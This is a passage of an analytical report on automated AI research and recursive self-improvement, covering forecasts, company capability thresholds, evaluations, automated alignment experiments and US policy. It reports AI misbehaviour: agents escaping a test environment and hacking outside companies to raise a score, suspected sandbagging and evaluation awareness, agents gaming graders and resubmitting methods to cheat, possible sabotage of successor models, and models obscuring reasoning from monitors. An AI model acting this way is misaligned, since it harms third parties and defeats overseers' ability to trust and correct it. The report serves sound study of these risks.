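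A self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in messier work. AI could then get rapidly better at making its own training cheaper without becoming much better at running a business. METR's evidence from Anthropic can't rule this out, because the company's index also measures tasks that are easy to check.

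### Naam's objections

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate a gap of less than a factor of two, but they rely on the fourfold gain in research effort that Anthropic staff reported over those 16 points. Their method would give a gap of about five if the real gain was 1.6 times, and about nine if it was 1.3 times. So their model would support a view close to Naam's only if the staff overestimated their gain by a factor of at least 2.5. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated theirs by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce the fourfold gain to about 2.7 and leave a gap of about 2.5, well below Naam's estimate.

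noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, lists Naam's main arguments. OpenAI's data show agents completing only short pieces of research. Each improvement in AI buys a smaller speedup than the last, and continued acceleration would need exponentially more chips and money. In September he could add that progress had not yet accelerated. METR's report has weakened this last argument but leaves the others standing, since one faster year is compatible with diminishing returns.

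The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. This supports the view that ideas are getting harder to find, an effect already included in the equation through β. Progress could still accelerate if AI raised research effort fast enough to compensate.

More copies of an agent may not provide that effort. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps solve many problems faster but does little to make harder problems solvable. On harder problems, the gains shrink quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. If so, a company that doubles its agents gets much less than twice the research effort. Naam acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like and that new ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

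Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went very quickly from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous problems by combining persistence with great skill. The comparison works well for the parts of AI research made up of many small, measurable improvements, but less well when the only convincing test of an idea is an expensive training run.

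### Forecasts of an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, a system that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. It does this partly by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons to the task length at which a company would no longer need human programmers. In April 2026, the group estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

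If an automated coder needs a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the 16 hours that METR gave for Mythos Preview in May 2026 would have to double seven times. At a little over four months per doubling, that would take until late 2028. At the older rate of seven months, it would take until mid-2030, and at the 89 days in METR's January figures, until early 2028. All three dates are within a few years, even though the rates are very different.

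The starting point and the target are the weaker parts of this argument. METR's 16-hour figure is a lower bound, and ordinary work is messier than METR's tasks. Nobody knows whether replacing a company's programmers requires a horizon of a month, a year or ten years. Making the target ten times longer or shorter adds or removes more than three doublings, or about 14 months at the current rate.

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's November report. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes an update from the AI Futures Project and a prediction by Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, of very rapid progress very soon. thezvi is slightly more cautious than the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks some people are overreacting, since much of what METR found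 matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about themselves.

An automated coder would not complete the loop on its own, because someone would still have to choose the experiments and interpret them.

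## Was AI research automation among the first dangerous capabilities?

AI research automation was the last of three dangerous capabilities to arrive, according to OpenAI's ratings. The company began applying its stronger safeguards for biology and chemistry in July 2025 and for hacking in February 2026, but it did not rate a released model as dangerous for self-improvement until November 2026. These dates count against the claim that automated AI research would come first. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that it would come before most other abilities matured, which is closer to what the best-known proponents of early automation predicted.

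### Two well-known predictions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He argued that this would not require robots or laboratories, because AI researchers read papers, think of experiments, write the code and interpret the results entirely on computers. This was his answer to sceptics of such forecasts, who had pointed to clumsy robots and slow laboratory work in biology. He expected that huge numbers of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that the resulting systems would solve robotics and much else.

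This reasoning explains why AI research might come before physical work, but not why it would come before hacking, since hackers also do their whole job on computers. We can't learn much from it about biological weapons either. Laboratory work slows down an AI doing biology by itself, but an AI that only gives advice can leave that work to the person it advises.

*AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives a more detailed order of events. It follows a fictional American company. Some of its authors expected the real events to take longer.

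| Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | A new model is especially good at helping with AI research. It is also a good hacker and could help terrorists design biological weapons |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster |
| March 2027 | AI surpasses the best human programmers, and algorithmic progress is about four times as fast |
| Around September 2027 | AI surpasses the best human AI researchers |
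| End of 2027 | AI surpasses people in nearly every field |

In *AI 2027*, hacking and help with biological weapons become dangerous well before AI takes over AI research. Automated research comes early only in that it arrives before most other skills become superhuman, and then helps to make them so.

The early part of this order has held up fairly well. OpenAI applied its biological safeguards three months after the scenario appeared and its hacking safeguards the following February. The biological part was not hard to forecast, because AI companies were already warning that their next models might reach that level of capability. The scenario's more surprising events are not due until 2027.

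### What the interviewed researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and most expected AI to get good at coding first and at AI research later. The interviewers divide the path into three stages: AI first speeds up each researcher's work, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. One professor said that in the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process. Four participants described the path by task length, from software tasks of one or two hours at the time of the interviews to research projects of more than 40 hours.

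The path from coding to research doesn't show that AI would automate research before it became dangerous in hacking or biology. Nor does the finding that 20 of the 25 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, because a risk can be urgent without being the first to arrive. OpenAI had also applied its biological safeguards before the interviews began, so the participants could not have been predicting that automated research would come before those safeguards.

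Field and colleagues also set a low bar. They asked participants about AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models, which the coding agents of 2025 arguably did already. The researcher who coined the term they used had meant AI that could replace any remote R&D worker at a leading company. OpenAI's agents were far from that in October 2026, when they still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks. The date at which AI research automation "arrives" can therefore differ by years depending on the definition.

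The group disagreed about what would happen after research was automated. Academic researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. People at the companies know more about the newest systems, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on rapid progress.

### The order at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of danger and sets two capability thresholds for each, High and the more serious Critical.

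| Date | Model | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Finding |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in self-improvement | Finding |

OpenAI gave the first two ratings as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model was dangerous. In July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway. It took the same approach to hacking in February 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both categories.

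The two later ratings are firmer. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It used similarly definite wording for GPT-6.2 Astra and self-improvement. If OpenAI had applied the same precautionary standard to self-improvement as to biology, it might have given an earlier model the High rating. The first date in the table would probably be later if OpenAI had required firm evidence in biology.

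The table also shows rating dates only for models that OpenAI was releasing. In the passages from the November system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets the High threshold for self-improvement, so an internal model may have met the threshold earlier. OpenAI's staff had used GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

The delay between having a model and releasing it could have been much longer. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected companies to keep the models internal mainly argued that a release would help competitors and that serving customers would use up chips needed for research. Those who expected a release mostly cited the need for revenue. A startup founder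 said AI companies had to raise another $20 billion every year and needed to show investors that they were growing.

So far, OpenAI seems to have put its need for revenue ahead of keeping its models internal. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on the day it published the rating, and one of its researchers advertised that people could use it for $20 a month. But companies can sell one model while using a stronger one internally. METR's examination of Anthropic included three models that the company had not released.

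### What High and Critical mean for self-improvement

To count as High in self-improvement, a model must have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model can meet this definition by helping people do research, even if it can't do research alone.

The Critical level requires fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. It would also recognise it by a generational improvement in models, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with this pace continuing for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks in 2024, it would have to take four weeks.

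Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, giving every researcher an equally productive assistant doubles labour and, with the same chips, makes research about 1.5 times as fast. A fivefold speedup would require about 19 times the labour. A company could therefore cross the High threshold and still be far from Critical.

OpenAI's plans also suggest a considerable gap. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 16 months after the High rating. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from High to Critical in seven months. An automated researcher wouldn't necessarily surpass human scientists, so OpenAI could reach its goal without meeting the Critical definition.

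OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely. In November, it added that its reports on AI-assisted research should not be read as a sign that it intends to pursue this. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of AI progress to lead to full recursive self-improvement, according to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

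### How OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra

The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which OpenAI published on 17 November 2026, divides its five tests of self-improvement into an initial and a secondary stage.

| Test | Stage | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
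| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Improve an already trained model at a given task, within limits on time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Train a model on data from a competition and make predictions that rank well against other solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to daily work at OpenAI because it uses real failed experiments. The other four measure success numerically, such as by speed, accuracy or rank. They resemble the public versions of these benchmarks, on which agents have improved quickly. None of the five requires the model to decide which research question is worth pursuing. This doesn't undermine a High rating, which requires the model to be a good assistant, but the tests could not establish a Critical rating.

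GPT-6.2 Astra improved most strikingly on NanoGPT, a result thezvi calls a huge jump. He thinks the five tests are too few to give a clear picture, but good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside OpenAI. He also criticises the company for showing little curiosity about why some scores fell.

A smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did not reach High, although the two models are very close on OpenAI's version of the Capabilities Index. Other tests showed substantial differences between them. So either the index leaves out much of what makes a model useful for research, or the threshold happens to fall between two models of fairly similar ability.

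OpenAI also has more direct evidence for the rating. In a poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer working with a 2024 model. That choice is close to the comparison in the definition of High. If the 28 were a random sample, we could be fairly confident that at least four-fifths of all the researchers would have answered the same way.

A researcher might prefer the model because it is available at any hour and needs no managing, even if the engineer would contribute more to the project over a year. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's first trial of programmers showed. But the result is so one-sided that it would hold even if a fair number of the judgements were mistaken. It also suggests that the model passed the threshold comfortably, which makes it more likely that an earlier model would have passed it too.

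Outside users were less enthusiastic about the new model, and thezvi reports mostly negative feedback in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it is what the user wanted. Such a model may do better on a test with a clear score than as an assistant on a loosely described project. OpenAI's researchers may be less affected because they know how to write precise instructions for it.

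### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic's order resembles OpenAI's. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This was also a precaution, because Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time set the AI research threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its current test is the sustained doubling of pace described earlier, and it did not find such a doubling in September 2026.

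Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has two critical levels for AI research. The first is that AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The second is that AI can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at about the same cost. During 2025, Google DeepMind reported early warnings for its Gemini models in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological risk, meaning a model might soon reach the critical levels in those areas. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical levels.

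OpenAI is therefore the only one of the three known to have declared a threshold for AI research crossed, but this doesn't show that its models are better at research. Its High threshold is lower, equivalent to giving each researcher one equally productive assistant. By the same rule of thumb, that gives a speedup of about 1.5, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind look for one closer to 2. Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 for September, so under OpenAI's definition it might have announced a crossing before OpenAI did.

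The three companies' results are also not independent evidence of the order in which dangerous capabilities emerged. The companies train similar models on similar text, and their staff read one another's safety policies. If they had all set the biological threshold relatively low, their models would all cross it before other thresholds.

### Why the dates can't be ranked directly

OpenAI's thresholds are based on how much a model can help different kinds of people. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat, whereas in self-improvement it means that a model is a valuable assistant to some of the world's most skilled AI researchers. Suppose a model has the knowledge of a good graduate student in both biology and machine learning. The novice could learn a great deal from it, but the researchers could learn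 little. A model equally good at both subjects would therefore reach High in biology long before it did in self-improvement.

OpenAI could reasonably answer that its levels are meant to reflect the severity of the possible harm rather than the difficulty of the skill. High means that a model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and Critical means that it could open up new ones. Giving a novice a little help with a biological weapon can be enough to do great harm, while the same amount of help is just useful to an AI researcher. If the levels are well chosen, the dates when models reached them show which dangers arrived first, though not which skills matured first.

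However, deciding which harms are equally severe takes judgment. Helping one more person make a known weapon is very different from speeding up all AI development, where the harm depends on what the later systems can do. If OpenAI had set the self-improvement threshold at, for example, a 20% increase in the pace of research, a model would have crossed it earlier, perhaps before GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity.

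The tests may also become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. In biology, its scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some gains and some losses. thezvi suspects the model was deliberately or habitually underperforming. The evaluators may have measured different skills, but if he is right, the biological danger could be higher than the official rating.

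Even with a perfect test, different skills are hard to compare. A better way to order them would be to use the same measure in every field, such as the date at which AI could do a full day's work as well as a mid-career professional. Companies could apply this to vaccine design, network defence and research engineering. It would measure skill separately from harm, so it would still not show which skill was the most dangerous.

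### Coding became dangerous first through hacking

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first OpenAI model to receive the High cybersecurity safeguards, nine months before any released model reached High in self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra then reached Critical in cybersecurity, also before OpenAI rated any released model High in self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, as Critical for hacking but still below High for self-improvement.

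A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Both standards are demanding, so a low threshold alone doesn't explain the earlier date.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known security flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra examine a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

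The features that made coding easy to learn also help explain why hacking came before research. A hacker needs to read unfamiliar code, notice mistakes and write programs, and coding agents practise all three when they repair software. A computer can quickly check whether an attack works, and the attacker usually needs only one way in, so a model can fail hundreds of times and still succeed. An AI researcher may have to wait for a long training run to learn whether an idea helps, and hundreds of failed runs at that scale would be impractical.

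Hacking also depends less on scarce chips than AI research does. A model that finds a flaw has finished most of the job, but one that writes an experiment still needs computing power to run it. A chip shortage could therefore delay automated AI research without delaying automated hacking much.

The danger was not confined to ratings, because in 2026 agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations.

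The same skill is valuable for defence. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla has started to release fixes. The model also helped researchers build working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, of which 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical and initially limited access to selected security teams. A Critical rating describes what a model can do, but the harm depends largely on who gets to use it first and how quickly others install the fixes.

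The early arrival of coding skill did lead to an early danger, but in software security rather than in AI research, as the argument predicts. Coding skill leads to harm much more directly in software security. Someone who reasoned in 2021 that coding would be the first skill to become dangerous would have been close to right, and mistaken only in overlooking software security.

### Speeding up research before crossing a threshold

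Thresholds are useful for deciding when to add safeguards, but faster research has effects before a model reaches one. Suppose AI makes a company's progress 1.3 times as fast for a year, which would be too little to reach OpenAI's High level by the rough calculation above. In twelve months, the company makes progress that would have taken 15.6 months at the old pace. Its next models, including any that are good at hacking or biology, arrive up to 3.6 months earlier, even though no model has crossed a threshold for self-improvement.

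Automated research could therefore have contributed to a danger that was officially recognised before it was. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity and, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), also the first whose training other models helped supervise in a significant role. While OpenAI was developing Astra, its coding agents went from doing less total work than its human researchers in June 2026 to logging 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour by September.

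It is unknown how much earlier Astra arrived as a result. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, which suggests that the agents were helping. But OpenAI acknowledged that researchers also had more computing power by then, which would have increased the number of experiments even without the agents.

Some of the danger in the self-improvement category doesn't depend on speed. In its November assessment, OpenAI warned that a research agent could alter test results, create unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. These actions might look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but later affect the next model. An agent could do this without being as useful as a mid-career engineer. It would need only enough access to the research and enough trust that nobody checked its work closely.

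## Does early coding skill make AI development safer or more dangerous?

An AI that programs well but lacks broader abilities could help with safety research before anyone builds a more dangerous system. It could also lead to that system being built sooner, and introduce mistakes into it that nobody notices.

### The hopeful case

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the hopeful case in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to automate research through many separate services, each doing a limited job with limited time and resources. One might propose designs for a new model, another train them, and others test the results. Together they could improve AI very quickly without any single system needing long-term goals of its own. People would still choose what to build, and they could have one service check another's work. Drexler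 argued that giving the services different training, information and roles would keep them from colluding.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for optimism. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. Hospitals, courts and companies will also need time to adopt AI, which people can use to find out what goes wrong. They say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it.

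Coding skill could also help with safety directly. In 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and have it work on alignment. Many alignment experiments are mostly software work: changing the training data or code, training a model and testing how it behaves. If agents become good at this work before they are able to do much harm, they can help with alignment while the risk is still low. OpenAI still gives automated alignment research as one of its reasons for building an automated AI researcher.

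### A test on ten kinds of bad behaviour

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, publicly available models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. For each one, five copies of Claude worked side by side for up to 48 hours:

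1. Other agents first survey the published research.
2. Each copy chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Claude, reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data, copy answers from a stronger model or don't match the paper.
4. The copy trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result where all five copies can see it.

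Each kind of behaviour had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing only the easy parts. With three benchmarks, a method that closed 30% of every gap would score 30%, while one that closed 90% of two gaps and none of the third would score zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

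For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Companies would need this arrangement if each model helped to align its successor. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% for alignment in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 spent the 60 hours trying to raise the same score that the researchers reported.

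### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours, from 28 people who each had up to eight hours. These people had published on the behaviours and had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents had large advantages, though. The people had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing the result, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best. Part of the agents' lead is therefore luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors of about 2 points in their scores, the highest-scoring method would on average look about 5 points better than it was. On three of the seven behaviours, every human idea scored zero, either because it failed to improve all the benchmarks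 or because it damaged the model's other abilities. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the idea by changing a setting.

The experiment therefore can't show that agents have better ideas than people. But it is good evidence that they can search for working methods cheaply, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, but both groups of agents had read the same published research, so neither worked without human ideas.

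Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. No cheating attempt became a winning method. However, Claude also confirmed which cases counted as cheating, and it may have excused some that a person would have counted.

### What the scores leave out

Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that already had benchmarks, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why this limitation matters for alignment. Researchers can give a model mathematics problems to make it better at mathematics, but they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to find out whether it would. They have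 to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how well the results predict whether the model would cause such harm.

People often misjudge alignment research, and AI agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. In most sciences, later experiments expose wrong conclusions, but an error in alignment research might not be discovered until a dangerous model has been released.

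Combining the evidence is also hard. Suppose a company has five tests, each of which misses a deceptive model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five miss the model about once in 3,000 cases. If half of each test's misses come from a cause shared by all five, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, all five miss it about once in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to get worse when copies of one model do the research, because the copies have the same training and blind spots.

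Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, and some take a long time to appear. Five agents could try 150 methods in less than two days because each training run took half an hour. If the bad behaviour appeared only after three days of work, the same search would take about three months. Chen and colleagues therefore worry, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues do, that automation will speed up safety research less than other AI research. That would weaken the hopeful case even if automated alignment research worked.

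### The worried case

OpenAI checks how its models' values carry over to new situations mainly by reading the reasoning they write before they act. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning during training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki warned in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that this check was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any.

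Pachocki concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. His essay includes no figures for the decline in monitoring, so outsiders can't tell how fast it is. Still, he was describing a weakness in his own company's main check, five days after the company had rated GPT-6 Astra a critical hacking risk.

He also thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular. The argument isn't entirely circular, because other developers may build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does, and a good defence could arrive in time to help. But if every company reasons this way, they will all go faster, and each will have more to defend against.

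Much of this happens out of sight, before a company releases a model. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research the leading laboratories have automated or how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments. They fear that AI could improve faster than governments and other institutions can respond. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, predicted that the automation would happen almost entirely out of public view. He thought the public might not notice even a dramatic acceleration, just as a bystander may see little difference between a car going 200 miles an hour and one going 300.

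Mistakes in research code can also outlast the model that made them. Suppose an agent writes a program to remove poor conversations from the training data, and the program mistakenly removes most of the conversations in which a model admits an error. The next model learns to admit errors less often. If that model helps write the tests for its successor, the tests may miss the same problem.

In a simpler example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. A hijacked or dishonest agent could make the same changes deliberately.

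### How the predictions have done

| Who | Prediction | Record up to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | AI automates AI research piece by piece | Supported so far |
| Drexler | The work is done by limited services, with no general agent | Mostly contradicted |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations adopt AI slowly | Partly supported in ordinary software, contradicted inside AI companies |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Risks come mainly from deployment | Contradicted by the July 2026 breach |
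| Leike and Sutskever | Automated researchers help to solve alignment | Supported where a benchmark exists, otherwise unknown |
| Pachocki; Sarma and colleagues | AI progress could outrun oversight | Some support |
| Ball | Automation happens almost entirely behind closed doors | Partly contradicted, because OpenAI has published figures and METR has examined Anthropic |
| Bowkis and colleagues; Sarma and colleagues | Errors or sabotage could affect later models | Too early to judge |

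Drexler expected specialised systems, but the agents that now do AI research are general language models with tools. Companies mostly use them as he described, on limited tasks that people choose, but this has not made them as safe as he hoped. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment in July and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Giving the agents a goal as narrow as any Drexler had in mind did not keep their methods narrow. His proposal for preventing collusion remains untested, because it depends on using systems that differ from one another.

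The breach also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where risks arise, since it happened during testing. Slow adoption elsewhere did not protect Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice looks better, because they recommend making society more resilient instead of relying on developers to keep every system under control.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the breach, which shows that a company can slow down when its oversight fails. But by then the agents had already reached other companies' systems. OpenAI's staff now spend more time on safety, but this can't show whether oversight is catching up, because they could spend more time without getting better results.

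Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an agent's mistake or sabotage made a later model dangerous. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a flaw would be hard to find and outsiders have little chance to look for it.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

OpenAI voluntarily published two reports on its own automation, in September and November 2026. It thinks it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Chan, Padarath and colleagues have proposed measures that companies could share, including how researchers spend their time, how companies split their spending between computing and staff, and how often AI systems subvert the research. A common standard would make the companies' figures easier to compare.

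Pachocki wants to go further and turn companies' safety frameworks into mandatory conditions for continued development. Outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce them.

Some US states already have binding rules. A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they write it themselves and can change it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks. The law therefore applies to research done before a release, but it doesn't require companies to tell the public how much AI is speeding up their work.

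Signatories of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The letter is not binding and, as The Decoder points out, does not call for a pause. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* counted 1,134 signatories at its launch, all employees of leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) names Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them.

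The open letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* justifies its call on the grounds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Suppose two companies would both prefer to spend an extra six months on safety. Each would lose customers and staff if it waited and the other didn't, so both carry on. They might both wait if each could reliably check that the other had slowed down.

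Such a check would have to cover more than one model, because OpenAI's researchers quickly found other uses for their chips when the company restricted GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI concluded that discussions about pacing should address what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

In September, the lawmakers behind three binding state AI safety laws also asked the laboratories to coordinate their pace. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

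Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes two bills introduced in September that would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version would stop companies from training or modifying any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until the department had staff and safety rules. Neither bill has become law.

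A pause defined this way might not stop automated research. Training the small models in the NanoGPT speedrun takes millions of times less computing than the bill's threshold, and agents already released could keep running such experiments. Developers could then apply any improvements to larger models when the pause ended. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, so its effect might depend on whether regulators counted coding agents among them.

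Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Republicans still hold the White House, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Both parties have supported bills that would make developers adopt a risk management framework. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a joint committee to deal with automated AI research. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.
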